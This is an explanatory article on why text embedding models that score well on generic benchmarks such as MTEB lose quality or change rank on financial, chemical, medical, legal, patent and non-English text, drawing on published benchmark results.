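# Why text embedding models tuned on generic benchmarks do worse on specialised and multilingual text

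## What are embedding models, and how is their quality measured?

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Training arranges these vectors so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. Software can then search a collection, sort it into groups or find duplicates by doing arithmetic on the vectors. Web search, recommendation systems and chatbots that look up documents before answering use these models.

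Embedding models can be downloaded or rented from a provider, and people often choose one by consulting the leaderboard of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public suite of tests. Those tests were developed mostly from general English text, such as encyclopaedia articles, web pages and forum posts. A bank searching its filings or a Polish hospital searching its case notes works with different text, so a high rank on the leaderboard may be a less useful guide than its engineers hope.

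### From text to vector

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It splits rare words into several pieces. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then computes a vector for every token. The vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, so "bond" gets a different vector in a chemistry paper than in a share prospectus.

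The last step, pooling, turns the token vectors into a single vector. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the token vectors and passes the mean through a final layer that outputs 3,072 numbers. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead adds an end-of-text marker to the input and keeps only the vector at that position. Each position in this network uses information from all the positions before it, so the last one has access to the whole text. With either method, a two-word query and a long report produce vectors of the same length.

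To compare two vectors $x$ and $y$, most systems compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The formula multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands, with a query at (3, 4) and a document at (4, 3). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A document at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0, because its products add up to 12 − 12 = 0. A document at (6, 8) has a similarity of exactly 1, because it points in the same direction as the query and dividing by the lengths removes their effect. For search, only the order of these values matters.

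Dense retrieval is search by vector comparison. The system computes the document vectors in advance, then embeds each query as it arrives and returns the documents with the nearest vectors. This makes search fast, but each document's vector is fixed before the query is known, so it has to serve every purpose a later reader might have. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by putting a task instruction before the query, though they still embed documents without one.

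The usual baseline for dense retrieval is BM25, a much older formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It needs no training, but a search for "heart attack" will miss a document that uses only the term "myocardial infarction", a weakness called the lexical gap.

### How the models learn which texts belong together

Training usually begins with a language model that has learned to predict missing or upcoming words from a very large body of text. This learning alone does not make it a good embedding model. In *MTEB*, Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) averaged the token vectors of BERT, a language model from Google, without further training. It scored 10.6 out of 100 on retrieval, while GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single vector whatever its context, scored 21.6.

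The second stage supplies pairs of texts that belong together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, the paper behind the E5 models, harvested such pairs from the web without human labelling: Reddit posts with comments, Stack Exchange questions with upvoted answers, titles of scientific papers with their abstracts. Most of the 1.3 billion pairs came from Reddit and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Wang and colleagues then trained a first model on this noisy heap and kept a pair only if the model ranked the true partner in the top two against a million random passages. About 270 million pairs survived. (A filter like this could also throw out good pairs in unusual language that the first model had not learned to match.)

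Multilingual models need pairs from many languages. The appendix to *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) lists translated sentences, multilingual news and web pages with their titles, as well as the English-style forum and science pairs.

From these pairs the model learns by contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes non-matching ones apart. The quantity it minimises, the contrastive loss, is

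$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s(q_i,p_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(q_i,p_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j}e^{s(q_i,p^-_{ij})/\tau}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $q_i$ is the $i$-th query and $p_i$ is the passage that belongs to it. The $p^-_{ij}$, numbered by $j$, are passages that do not belong to that query. The function $s$ is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$, the temperature, is a small positive number that magnifies differences between similarities. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability the model gives to the correct passage. Its negative logarithm is close to 0 when this probability is close to 1, and grows as the probability falls.

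The wrong passages don't have to be collected separately, because the partners of all the other queries in the same training batch serve as wrong passages. Wang and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Nearly all of these negatives are easy, though, and the model learns little from easy ones. With $\tau$ = 0.02, the value in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), and a true partner at a similarity of 0.80, the loss against a single wrong passage at 0.50 is less than a millionth, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The loss against a wrong passage at 0.78 is 0.31.

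Developers therefore look for hard negatives, which are non-matching texts that look like matches. According to the survey *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a common method is to run BM25 or the strongest available search model on the query and take documents not labelled as relevant from near the top of the results. Some of these documents are in fact relevant but lack a label. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by ignoring any candidate whose similarity exceeds the true match's by more than 0.1.

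Hard negatives do most of their work in the third stage, fine-tuning on smaller, labelled collections. For E5 there were three:

- MS MARCO, which pairs web-search questions with passages that answer them
- Natural Questions, which pairs search questions with Wikipedia passages
- a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, where the labels record whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it

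In the inference data, Wang and colleagues used the contradicting sentence as the hard negative, even when it shared many words with the first sentence. In the Reddit pairs from the earlier stage, a comment counts as a match for its post even if it disagrees with the post. For an embedding model, "similar" therefore means roughly what was treated as similar in its training pairs, which may differ from what a lawyer or a chemist means by the word.

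The content of the training stages has changed more than their order. E5 used web pairs in the second stage, while Zhang and colleagues used about 150 million pairs written by a language model and reused about 12 million of the better ones in fine-tuning. *Giga-Embeddings*, from August 2026, still goes from broad contrastive pretraining to retrieval fine-tuning with hard negatives, then adds a stage that mixes retrieval with classification, clustering and sentence similarity. Developers also merge finished models by combining their weights. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) merged its multilingual model with a counterpart trained only on English data to raise the English scores.

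### Scoring a ranked list

The standard measure for retrieval is nDCG@10, or normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It gives credit for each relevant document and discounts the credit by position:

$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

where $r$ is the rank and $g_r$ the relevance grade of the document at that rank, often just 1 or 0. Dividing by the DCG@10 of the best possible ordering gives nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1.

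If a query has one relevant document and the system ranks it third, the credit is 1/log₂(4) = 0.5. The best possible ordering would rank it first, for a credit of 1, so the score is 0.5, or 50 on the 0 to 100 scale that most tables use. The same document would score 63 at rank 2, 29 at rank 10 and 0 at rank 11. A benchmark then averages the scores over all queries, which hides how much they vary. A mean of 50 could come from a system that always ranks the right document third, or from one that ranks it first for half the queries and outside the top 10 for the rest.

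*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure because precision and recall ignore the order of results, and the other common ranking measures cannot handle several grades of relevance.

### BEIR, MTEB and MMTEB

Before BEIR, researchers mostly trained a retrieval model on one large dataset, such as MS MARCO or Natural Questions, and tested it on the same one. Thakur and colleagues wanted to know how such models would do on text they had not trained on. They collected 18 public English datasets for nine kinds of search task, among them fact-checking, citation prediction and the detection of duplicate questions. Much of the text came from Wikipedia, news, Twitter and online forums, but three of the datasets were biomedical and one was about finance. They also reported scores on MS MARCO and left them out of the comparison, since most of the systems had trained on it. BM25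 proved hard to beat, and dense models often fell below it. (E5 was the first model to pass it on BEIR without any labelled data, by 44.2 to 41.7 for the largest version.)

A year later, Muennighoff and colleagues built MTEB because developers were testing embeddings on sentence similarity and then using them for search or clustering. Similarity scores poorly predict how well embeddings perform on those tasks. MTEB combines 58 datasets covering eight types of task and has a public leaderboard. Its retrieval datasets come from BEIR.

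| Task | What the test requires | Datasets | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | find the relevant documents in a collection | 15 | nDCG@10 |
| Classification | label texts, with a simple classifier on top of the vectors | 12 | accuracy |
| Clustering | group texts by topic | 11 | v-measure |
| Sentence similarity | rate how alike two texts are | 10 | rank correlation with human ratings |
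| Reranking | put a short list in order for a query | 4 | mean average precision |
| Pair classification | spot duplicates and paraphrases | 3 | average precision |
| Bitext mining | match sentences with their translations | 2 | F1 |
| Summarisation | grade machine-written summaries | 1 | rank correlation with human ratings |

The headline English score is a plain average over 56 of these datasets (all but the two for translation). It combines quantities that have little to do with each other, so a one-point gap has no fixed meaning. The average can also mislead someone choosing a model for a search engine. In the first round of results, ST5-XXL had the best average, 59.5, but scored only 42.2 on retrieval. The version of SGPT-5.8B trained on MS MARCO averaged 58.8 but scored 50.3 on retrieval, about eight points higher than ST5-XXL.

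MTEB covered 112 languages, but mostly through one translation-matching dataset with 1,000 sentences per language, and its retrieval and clustering tests were only in English. Of the 15 retrieval datasets, five involved searching Wikipedia, one concerned finance, and none covered law or chemistry.

In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) expanded the MTEB suite through an open collaboration to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, adding new kinds of test such as code search and long documents. From this pool they assembled several smaller benchmarks, including one for European languages, one for the languages of India and a general multilingual one of 131 tasks. They removed machine-translated datasets from the multilingual benchmark, along with highly domain-specific ones such as code retrieval, so the main multilingual ranking still leans towards general text by design.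 Low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data to train on, appear mainly in the benchmark's translation-matching and classification tasks. The MTEB project has kept growing and now describes the suite as covering more than 1,000 languages, images as well as text, and specialised retrieval in law, code and healthcare.

The same collaboration produced a second version of the English benchmark, with 41 tasks. Enevoldsen and colleagues wanted to test how models do on unfamiliar data, so they left out MS MARCO and Natural Questions. Developers fine-tune on these two datasets so often that scores on them are a poor measure of this. (The new benchmark is separate from the second version of the MTEB software, which MTEB (2025) announced that October.)

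When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their largest E5 model, its average score on BEIR rose from 44.2 to 50.0. The average gain was 19.6 points on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which were in the fine-tuning data, but only 3.6 points on the other thirteen datasets. Among those thirteen, the score on a set of Covid-19 papers rose from 61.8 to 78.3, while the score on finance questions fell from 43.2 to 38.6. Fine-tuning on labelled data from general search can therefore improve results in one specialised field and worsen them in another.

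The smaller English models that Enevoldsen and colleagues tried scored worse on the new version than on the old one. The researchers think the likely reason is that these models had trained on the two datasets that were removed. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the new version also dropped other tasks whose results were easy to predict from the rest. The overall order of models changed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions.

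### What "tuned on generic benchmarks" covers

The most direct way to tune a model on a benchmark is to train it on the benchmark's own training sets. Many MTEB datasets have separate training and test sets, and no rule forbids using the training sets. Tao and colleagues tabulate the fine-tuning data of nine well-known models. All nine were trained on three MTEB datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, and eight were trained on MS MARCO. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025), written by people who help run the benchmark, treats this as a separate and subtler problem than training on the test questions. The leaderboard tracks it with a "zero-shot score", the share of a benchmark's datasets that a model was not trained on.

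A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark by trying many data mixtures and settings and releasing the version that scores best. Shanbhogue and colleagues, for instance, adjusted the batch size for each training task to improve results on the corresponding evaluation. Businesses then use the leaderboard to choose a model, which is one of the purposes Chung and colleagues give for it. The developer's choices can determine a model's rank there even if the model was never trained on any benchmark dataset.

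Embedding models that do well on generic benchmarks tend to score lower on text from specialised fields and text in languages other than English. Their ranking also changes, so the model that leads on general text is often not the best one for specialised or non-English text.

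## How much quality do they lose on specialised text?

On specialised text, general models may score lower, rank differently against each other, or do worse than a model trained for the field. These are separate findings, though papers on the subject often treat them as one. If every model's score dropped by five points, the model at the top of the leaderboard would still be the best. A general model can also score lower on legal text than on MTEB and still outperform every legal model.

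### Finance

Tang and Yang (2024), in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, built FinMTEB, a financial counterpart to MTEB, from 64 English and Chinese datasets. The texts include annual reports, earnings calls, financial news, complaints to a US consumer agency and a dictionary of financial terms. The datasets cover seven of MTEB's eight task types, all but translation matching. Tang and Yang ran seven general models on FinMTEB and set the results beside the same models' scores on the MTEB leaderboard:

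| Model | MTEB | FinMTEB | Change | Rank among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 | −8.58 | 1 → 2 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.16 | 59.98 | −7.18 | 2 → 4 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 | 64.75 | −1.88 | 3 → 1 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 | 58.95 | −5.28 | 4 → 5 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 | −0.90 | 5 → 3 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 | −4.75 | 6 → 6 |
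| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.53 | 54.31 | −2.22 | 7 → 7 |

All seven models scored lower on finance, by 4.4 points on average, but the losses ranged from less than one point for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to almost nine for bge-en-icl. Bge-en-icl lost more than four times as much as e5-mistral-7b-instruct, although both start from the same language model, Mistral 7B. The difference probably comes from how their developers turned Mistral into an embedding model, since Mistral was trained on the same financial text in both cases.

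The order changed too. Someone choosing between those two models by their MTEB scores would pick bge-en-icl, which leads by five points, and would get the weaker one for finance. (Tang and Yang also compared the rankings task by task and found no significant correlation, and they tried to rule out harder texts as the cause of the losses.)

Some of the losses are smaller in a later paper, *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025), which tested 15 models on the 35 English datasets. Bge-large-en-v1.5 scored 63.01 instead of 58.95, and instructor-base 58.86 instead of 54.79, while bge-en-icl, e5-mistral-7b-instruct and text-embedding-3-small had exactly the same scores as before. With the new scores, the average loss is 3.2 points, and five of the seven models lose less than 2.3.

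The two benchmarks also weigh the tasks differently. MTEB averages over datasets, so its 15 retrieval datasets make up more than a quarter of the score. The FinMTEB figures are averages over the seven task types, so sentence similarity, with two English datasets, counts as much as retrieval, with ten. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Universal Embedders*, list the MTEB task scores of e5-mistral-7b-instruct, which makes a like-for-like comparison possible:

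| Task | MTEB | FinMTEB | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 60.2 | 98.8 | +38.5 |
| Summarisation | 31.4 | 52.8 | +21.4 |
| Retrieval | 56.9 | 67.5 | +10.6 |
| Clustering | 50.3 | 57.8 | +7.6 |
| Classification | 78.5 | 64.5 | −14.0 |
| Pair classification | 88.3 | 73.9 | −14.4 |
| Sentence similarity | 84.6 | 38.0 | −46.6 |
| Average of the seven | 64.3 | 64.8 | +0.4 |

With the same averaging method on both benchmarks, the model scores slightly higher on finance instead of 1.88 points lower. The result for bge-large-en-v1.5 is similar, at 62.6 on MTEB and 63.0 on FinMTEB. Equal weighting lowers each model's MTEB average by about two points. A correction of that size would reduce bge-en-icl's loss but not eliminate it.

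The averages are nearly equal because large differences cancel out. The model scored about ten points higher on financial retrieval than on MTEB's, which may only mean that the financial collections are easier to search. Its score fell most in sentence similarity, by 47 points. The two English datasets for this task test whether a model can detect subtle shifts of meaning in company reports. A bag-of-words baseline, which only counts the words in each text, scored 48.5 on them, while the best neural model in the 2025 paper scored 43.8. Tang and Yang attribute this partly to the standard phrasing in annual reports, which they think acts as noise for neural models but helps exact word matching. These results are therefore less of a concern for a bank that wants to search its filings than for one that wants to detect small changes in what a company reports.

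### Chemistry

In chemistry, too, whether scores rise or fall depends on the task. *ChemTEB* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2024) ran 34 models on 35 datasets and compared the results with MTEB. Scores were much lower than on MTEB in pair classification, where a model decides, for instance, whether two texts describe the same compound. They were mostly higher in retrieval and classification.

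Five of the nine pair-classification datasets contain SMILES strings, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as letters and symbols (ethanol is CCO). In a harder test, the models had to match thousands of SMILES strings with the compounds' names, descriptions or formulas. The best model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, scored 0.6 out of 100. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues say this is because no general-purpose model had been trained on SMILES. These results measure how well models handle a chemical notation, and a model that does badly on them could still handle an English paragraph about solvents well.

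The higher scores aren't very reassuring either, because both retrieval datasets consist of the chemistry questions in Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which developers routinely use to fine-tune embedding models. Fifteen of the 17 classification datasets come from Wikipedia articles, and Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues think this is why the models scored well on them. The other two use safety data sheets, the only workplace documents in the benchmark. *REZE* (2026), a paper on adapting embedding models that uses both FinMTEB and ChemTEB, cautions that public benchmarks of this kind can be shallow compared with real professional text. A general model may well do worse on a laboratory's own files than on ChemTEB.

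Model size did not predict the results well. The smallest multilingual E5 model had the best retrieval score, 76, while the largest scored 67.

### Medicine

*Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedTEB, a benchmark of 51 tasks drawn from research papers, exam questions, trial registrations, Wikipedia and MIMIC-IV, a collection of anonymised hospital records. The paper tests 17 models but does not compare their scores with MTEB, so it cannot show that general models do worse on medicine than on general text. It does give some idea of which medical texts models handle poorly.

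Khodadad and colleagues write that the jargon in the hospital notes makes them harder than Wikipedia's medical articles, but all 17 models scored higher on the notes. GTE Base, the best of the general models, averaged 53 on the notes and 43 on Wikipedia. These averages don't settle which text is harder, because they also depend on the mix of tasks. The notes appear in all four of the benchmark's task types, while the Wikipedia articles are absent from pair classification, where even the weakest models scored above 60.

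Comparing two models on the same text avoids this problem. The researchers built one of them, MedTE, by further training the other, GTE Base, on two million pairs of medical texts. If general training left gaps, MedTE should outperform GTE Base most where those gaps were.

| Source of the texts | GTE Base | MedTE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial registrations | 72 | 81 | +9 |
| Hospital notes (MIMIC-IV) | 53 | 61 | +8 |
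| US medical licensing questions | 39 | 45 | +6 |
| Wikipedia | 43 | 45 | +2 |
| Consumer health questions | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Indian medical entrance questions | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Full-text papers (PubMed Central) | 28 | 27 | −1 |
| Research abstracts (PubMed) | 90 | 87 | −3 |
| Biology preprints (bioRxiv) | 89 | 86 | −3 |
| Medical preprints (medRxiv) | 78 | 74 | −4 |

The largest gains were on trial registrations and hospital notes. On research abstracts and preprints, the general model was already slightly better than the medical one. The data that general models train on may explain this difference. E5's web training pairs, for example, included the titles of scientific papers matched with their abstracts, whereas hospital notes are confidential and rarely reach the web.

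### Law, patents and telecommunications

The evidence from law is mainly about rankings. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) tested 21 models on ten English-language datasets from six jurisdictions. One pairs US bar exam questions with case law, and another pairs questions from an Australian tax forum with official guidance. Gemini Embedding, the predecessor of Gemini Embedding 2, ranked first on MTEB at the time but seventh on the legal benchmark, with a score of 80.9. Voyage 3.5 ranked 23rd on MTEB but third on the legal benchmark, with 84.1.

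The jump from 23rd to third exaggerates the change, because the MTEB leaderboard ranks many models that Butler and colleagues did not test. The reversal between the two models is real, though, and the type of document explains much of it:

| Type of document | Gemini Embedding | Voyage 3.5 | Best of the 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation and regulatory guidance | 91.1 | 88.8 | 91.5 |
| Contracts and licences | 77.9 | 85.9 | 86.1 |
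| Court decisions | 75.5 | 79.1 | 83.0 |

Gemini Embedding is almost the best model for legislation but trails by eight points on contracts. A law firm would need to know which of the two it searches more before the MTEB ranking or the average legal score could help it choose a model.

*Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) tested 22 models on 113,148 English-language patents for assistive technology. Given one patent, a model had to find others linked to it by a citation. The best model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-Embed-Nemotron, scored 19.7, about what a system would get by ranking a cited patent first for one query in five and finding nothing for the rest. Scores above 50 are common on MTEB's retrieval tasks. But the patent test counts a patent that closely resembles the query as a wrong answer if no citation links the two, so a low score could reflect how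 the test defines relevance as much as any weakness in the models.

KaLM-Gemma3, the largest model in the study with 12 billion parameters and one of the leading models on MTEB, came eighth in patent retrieval. BM25 beat several of the neural models. Within a model family, larger versions did better, as they usually do on general text.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also separated citations within one class of technology from citations between classes, such as a mobility patent citing a vision patent. Every model scored 55 to 65% lower on citations between classes, and fine-tuning on patents did not close the gap. Both kinds of citation are between patents, so unfamiliarity with patents in general cannot explain the difference.

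*TeleEmbedBench* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026), a telecommunications benchmark, tested eight models on the field's acronym-heavy documents and source code. Models built on large language models, such as Qwen3 Embedding and Google's EmbeddingGemma, clearly beat older and smaller ones, so progress on general text did carry over. Instructions written for the field improved retrieval of source code but worsened retrieval of technical specifications written in ordinary language.

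### General models against specialists

If general models lack something that a field requires, models trained for the field should beat them. In several benchmarks they do, but not in all:

| Benchmark | Best general model | Best specialist | Specialist's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMTEB, English | voyage-3-large, 67.65 | Fin-E5, 67.67 | +0.02 |
| MLEB | Qwen3 Embedding 8B, 82.96 | Kanon 2 Embedder, 86.03 | +3.07 |
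| MedTEB | GTE Base, 52.9 | MedTE, 57.8 | +4.9 |
| ChemTEB, retrieval only | multilingual E5 small, 76 | Chemical BERT, 17 | −59 |

On the benchmarks where a specialised model scores highest, the people who built the benchmark also trained the model. Tang and Yang made Fin-E5, Khodadad and colleagues made MedTE, and Butler and colleagues work at Isaacus, which sells Kanon 2 Embedder. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Tang and Yang checked for overlap between their training data and the benchmark, while Khodadad and colleagues removed the benchmark's texts from their training data. But someone who builds both a model and a test is likely to base both on the same idea of the field.

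Models that tie on average can also differ clearly on a particular task. Fin-E5 beat the general model voyage-3-large by seven points on classification but lost to it by 3.6 on retrieval, so voyage-3-large is the better choice for financial search. In law, the line between general and specialised models is slightly blurred. According to Butler and colleagues, Voyage 3 Large and Voyage 3.5, which came second and third, also had some optimisation for legal text. Qwen3 Embedding 8B, for which they mention no such optimisation, still beat Voyage Law 2, an older model made specifically for legal search, by 83.0 to 79.6.

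The surprising chemistry result makes sense given how Chemical BERT was trained. It learned to predict missing words in chemical text but never had contrastive training. Without that, training on a lot of specialised text does little for an embedding model. Older specialist models in other fields have the same weakness. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, averaged 42.1 on FinMTEB, below the bag-of-words baseline's 45.0. On MedTEB, four medical models of this type scored between 35 and 39, about the same as ordinary BERT at 36.

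Even recent specialists can lose. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests retrieval for clinical questions about rare cases that treatment guidelines do not cover. MedEmbed, a medical family that did have contrastive training, comes in the same three sizes as the general BGE models:

| Size | BGE (general) | MedEmbed (medical) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 58.9 | 52.8 |
| Base | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| Large | 75.9 | 65.1 |

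On the rare cases, BGE scored higher than MedEmbed at every size. But on MedTEB, the base version of MedEmbed scored 53.9 and the base version of BGE 51.6, so which model is better for medicine depends on the benchmark. BM25, a keyword search method, scored 67.3 on the rare cases, higher than all of the 13 neural models except the large BGE. These medical results are a counterexample to *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (2026), which introduces a small legal model and describes the benefits of adapting models to a field as consistent.

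Differences in model size complicate nearly all such comparisons. MedTE beat general models on MedTEB, but those models had at most 137 million parameters. In *CardioEmbed* (2025), MedTE did worse overall than Qwen3-8B, a general model about 70 times its size. A model trained only for cardiology did best on cardiology retrieval. On patents, general models with 8 billion parameters did best at both retrieval and classification, ahead of two patent models with at most 344 million.

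In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found an early sign that a large general model could make up for a lack of training in a specific field. They fine-tuned BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 7 billion parameters, on English data only, then tested it on Chinese search in three fields against a much smaller retriever trained on text and search data from each field. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query full credit if the first relevant document is in first place, half if second, a third if third, and so on, with no credit beyond the tenth. They also measured recall, here the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 1,000 results.

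| Field | Reciprocal rank, general | Reciprocal rank, specialist | Recall, general | Recall, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | 29.6 | 28.9 | 88.9 | 92.6 |
| Entertainment video | 26.7 | 26.3 | 90.7 | 93.5 |
| Medicine | 34.3 | 33.9 | 70.5 | 76.9 |

The general model ranked the top results as well as the specialists did, even though nobody had fine-tuned it on that language. It missed more of the relevant documents, which matters if a second model is going to reorder a long list of candidates. The 1-billion-parameter version did much worse than the specialists on both measures, so the 7-billion-parameter model did well because of its size as well as its general training.

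Comparing a specialist model with the general model it started from holds size constant. Fin-E5, which started from e5-mistral-7b-instruct, scored 2.9 points higher than that model on FinMTEB. MedTE, which started from GTE Base, scored 4.9 points higher than it on MedTEB, though MedTE had been trained on texts from many of the same sources as the test. These gains are a more direct estimate of what the general models lacked than the gap between their MTEB scores and their scores on a field's benchmark, because each gain compares two models on the same benchmark.

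## How much quality do they lose outside English?

Search outside English can involve three different tasks. In search within one language, the system has to find, for example, Swahili documents for a Swahili query. In cross-lingual retrieval, the query and the documents are in different languages, as when the system has to find an English passage for a Tamil question. In a mixed pool, one collection holds documents in many languages, and the system has to find the relevant ones whatever their language. A model may lose little quality on one of these tasks and a lot on another.

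Leaderboard averages don't measure these losses. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) lists the retrieval scores of several small models on MTEB's English and multilingual suites. Granite's 311-million-parameter text model scored 52.6 on the English suite and 65.2 on the multilingual one, and Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 scored 51.3 and 60.6. The two suites contain different tasks, and the multilingual scores are probably higher because those tasks are easier, not because both models handle other languages better than English. Measuring a loss requires the same queries and documents in each language.

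### Search within one language

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfrIFact*, built such a test for English and ten African languages. They started with English health articles from the World Health Organization's website and used human translations of them. Annotators wrote 848 claims about the articles in English, and native speakers translated the claims as well. Given a claim, a model had to find the article it was about among articles in the same language. The scores are nDCG@10:

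| Model | Parameters | English | Average of ten African languages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.56 billion | 62.9 | 42.4 | −20.5 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 8 billion | 58.2 | 31.8 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 55.8 | 25.9 | −29.9 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 4B | 4 billion | 54.6 | 29.4 | −25.2 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.56 billion | 52.4 | 36.6 | −15.8 |

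These losses are much larger than the average losses of three to four points on financial text. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct lost a third of its English score, and the smallest Qwen3 model lost more than half. The ranking also changed, so someone choosing by English scores would pick Qwen3 Embedding 8B over multilingual-e5-large, even though it scores about five points lower on African languages.

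Scores differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The next table lists two models' scores for each language alongside the amount of text in that language in MADLAD, a public collection of web text. Neither model was trained on exactly that collection, so the amounts are only a rough guide to how much of each language was in the models' training data.

| Language | Script | Web text (MB) | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | Loss from English | Qwen3 Embedding 8B | Loss from English |
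|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Latin | 2,400 | 51.7 | −11.2 | 40.3 | −17.9 |
| Hausa | Latin | 630 | 37.2 | −25.7 | 20.8 | −37.4 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 509 | 42.6 | −20.3 | 37.3 | −20.9 |
| Shona | Latin | 266 | 38.4 | −24.5 | 25.8 | −32.4 |
| Zulu | Latin | 257 | 43.3 | −19.6 | 28.5 | −29.7 |
| Igbo | Latin | 251 | 43.8 | −19.1 | 29.3 | −28.9 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 239 | 31.3 | −31.6 | 23.4 | −34.8 |
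| Oromo | Latin | 88 | 47.6 | −15.3 | 38.5 | −19.7 |
| Twi | Latin | 25 | 42.0 | −20.9 | 35.4 | −22.8 |
| Wolof | Latin | 5 | 46.4 | −16.5 | 38.6 | −19.6 |

Swahili has by far the most text and the smallest loss, but across the ten languages, the rank correlation between the amount of text and the score is close to zero for both models (−0.07 and −0.18). For example, both models did better on Wolof than on Hausa, though Wolof has less than a hundredth as much text.

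The test itself may be part of the reason. Azime and colleagues could draw on an existing set of 334 translated articles for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, but had only 93 articles translated for the other five languages. If the search collections differed in size in the same way, there were fewer wrong articles for a Wolof query to retrieve, which would make Wolof, Oromo and Twi look easier than they are.

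Amharic is the only one of the ten languages written in a non-Latin script. Its quality loss was about average for multilingual-e5-large-instruct and smaller than average for Qwen3, so a different script did not by itself cause an unusually large loss. One language is weak evidence, though, and cross-lingual tests cover more scripts.

### Cross-lingual retrieval

*EmbeddingGemma* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) reports results on XTREME-UP, which tests how well models retrieve English passages for queries in 20 under-represented languages. XTREME-UP scores are mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results, scaled from 0 to 100. The table shows each model's average over all 20 languages and its scores for three of them, next to its average on the multilingual MTEB benchmark.

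| Model | Multilingual MTEB | XTREME-UP average | Hindi | Tamil | Boro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding | 68.4 | 64.3 | – | – | – |
| EmbeddingGemma | 61.2 | 47.7 | 63.2 | 50.3 | 12.1 |
| voyage-3-large | – | 39.2 | 54.3 | 36.0 | 7.9 |
| bge-m3 | 59.6 | 26.9 | 35.1 | 31.0 | 1.8 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 58.9 | 18.8 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 63.2 | 18.7 | 30.6 | 22.9 | 1.5 |
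| jina-embeddings-v3 | 58.4 | 8.5 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 64.3 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 3.7 | 0.3 |

Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B has the second-highest MTEB score in the table but the lowest XTREME-UP score, an average of 6.6. A system would get that average if it ranked the right passage first for one query in fifteen and missed it for all the others. If a team picked this model from the multilingual leaderboard to let Tamil speakers search English documents, the search would hardly work.

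The test has no English queries, so Hindi is the closest available baseline. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 40.4 in Hindi but 6.0 in Tamil, while bge-m3 scored only four points lower in Tamil than in Hindi. The size of a language gap therefore depends heavily on the model.

Script alone explains little here. Hindi, Maithili, Chhattisgarhi and Boro all use the Devanagari script. EmbeddingGemma scored 60.7 in Maithili and 59.0 in Chhattisgarhi, close to its 63.2 in Hindi, but only 12.1 in Boro. Maithili and Chhattisgarhi are related to Hindi and share many words with it. Boro belongs to the Tibeto-Burman family and does not. (Vera and colleagues describe all 20 languages as Indo-European, but Boro and Manipuri are Tibeto-Burman, and Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam are Dravidian.)

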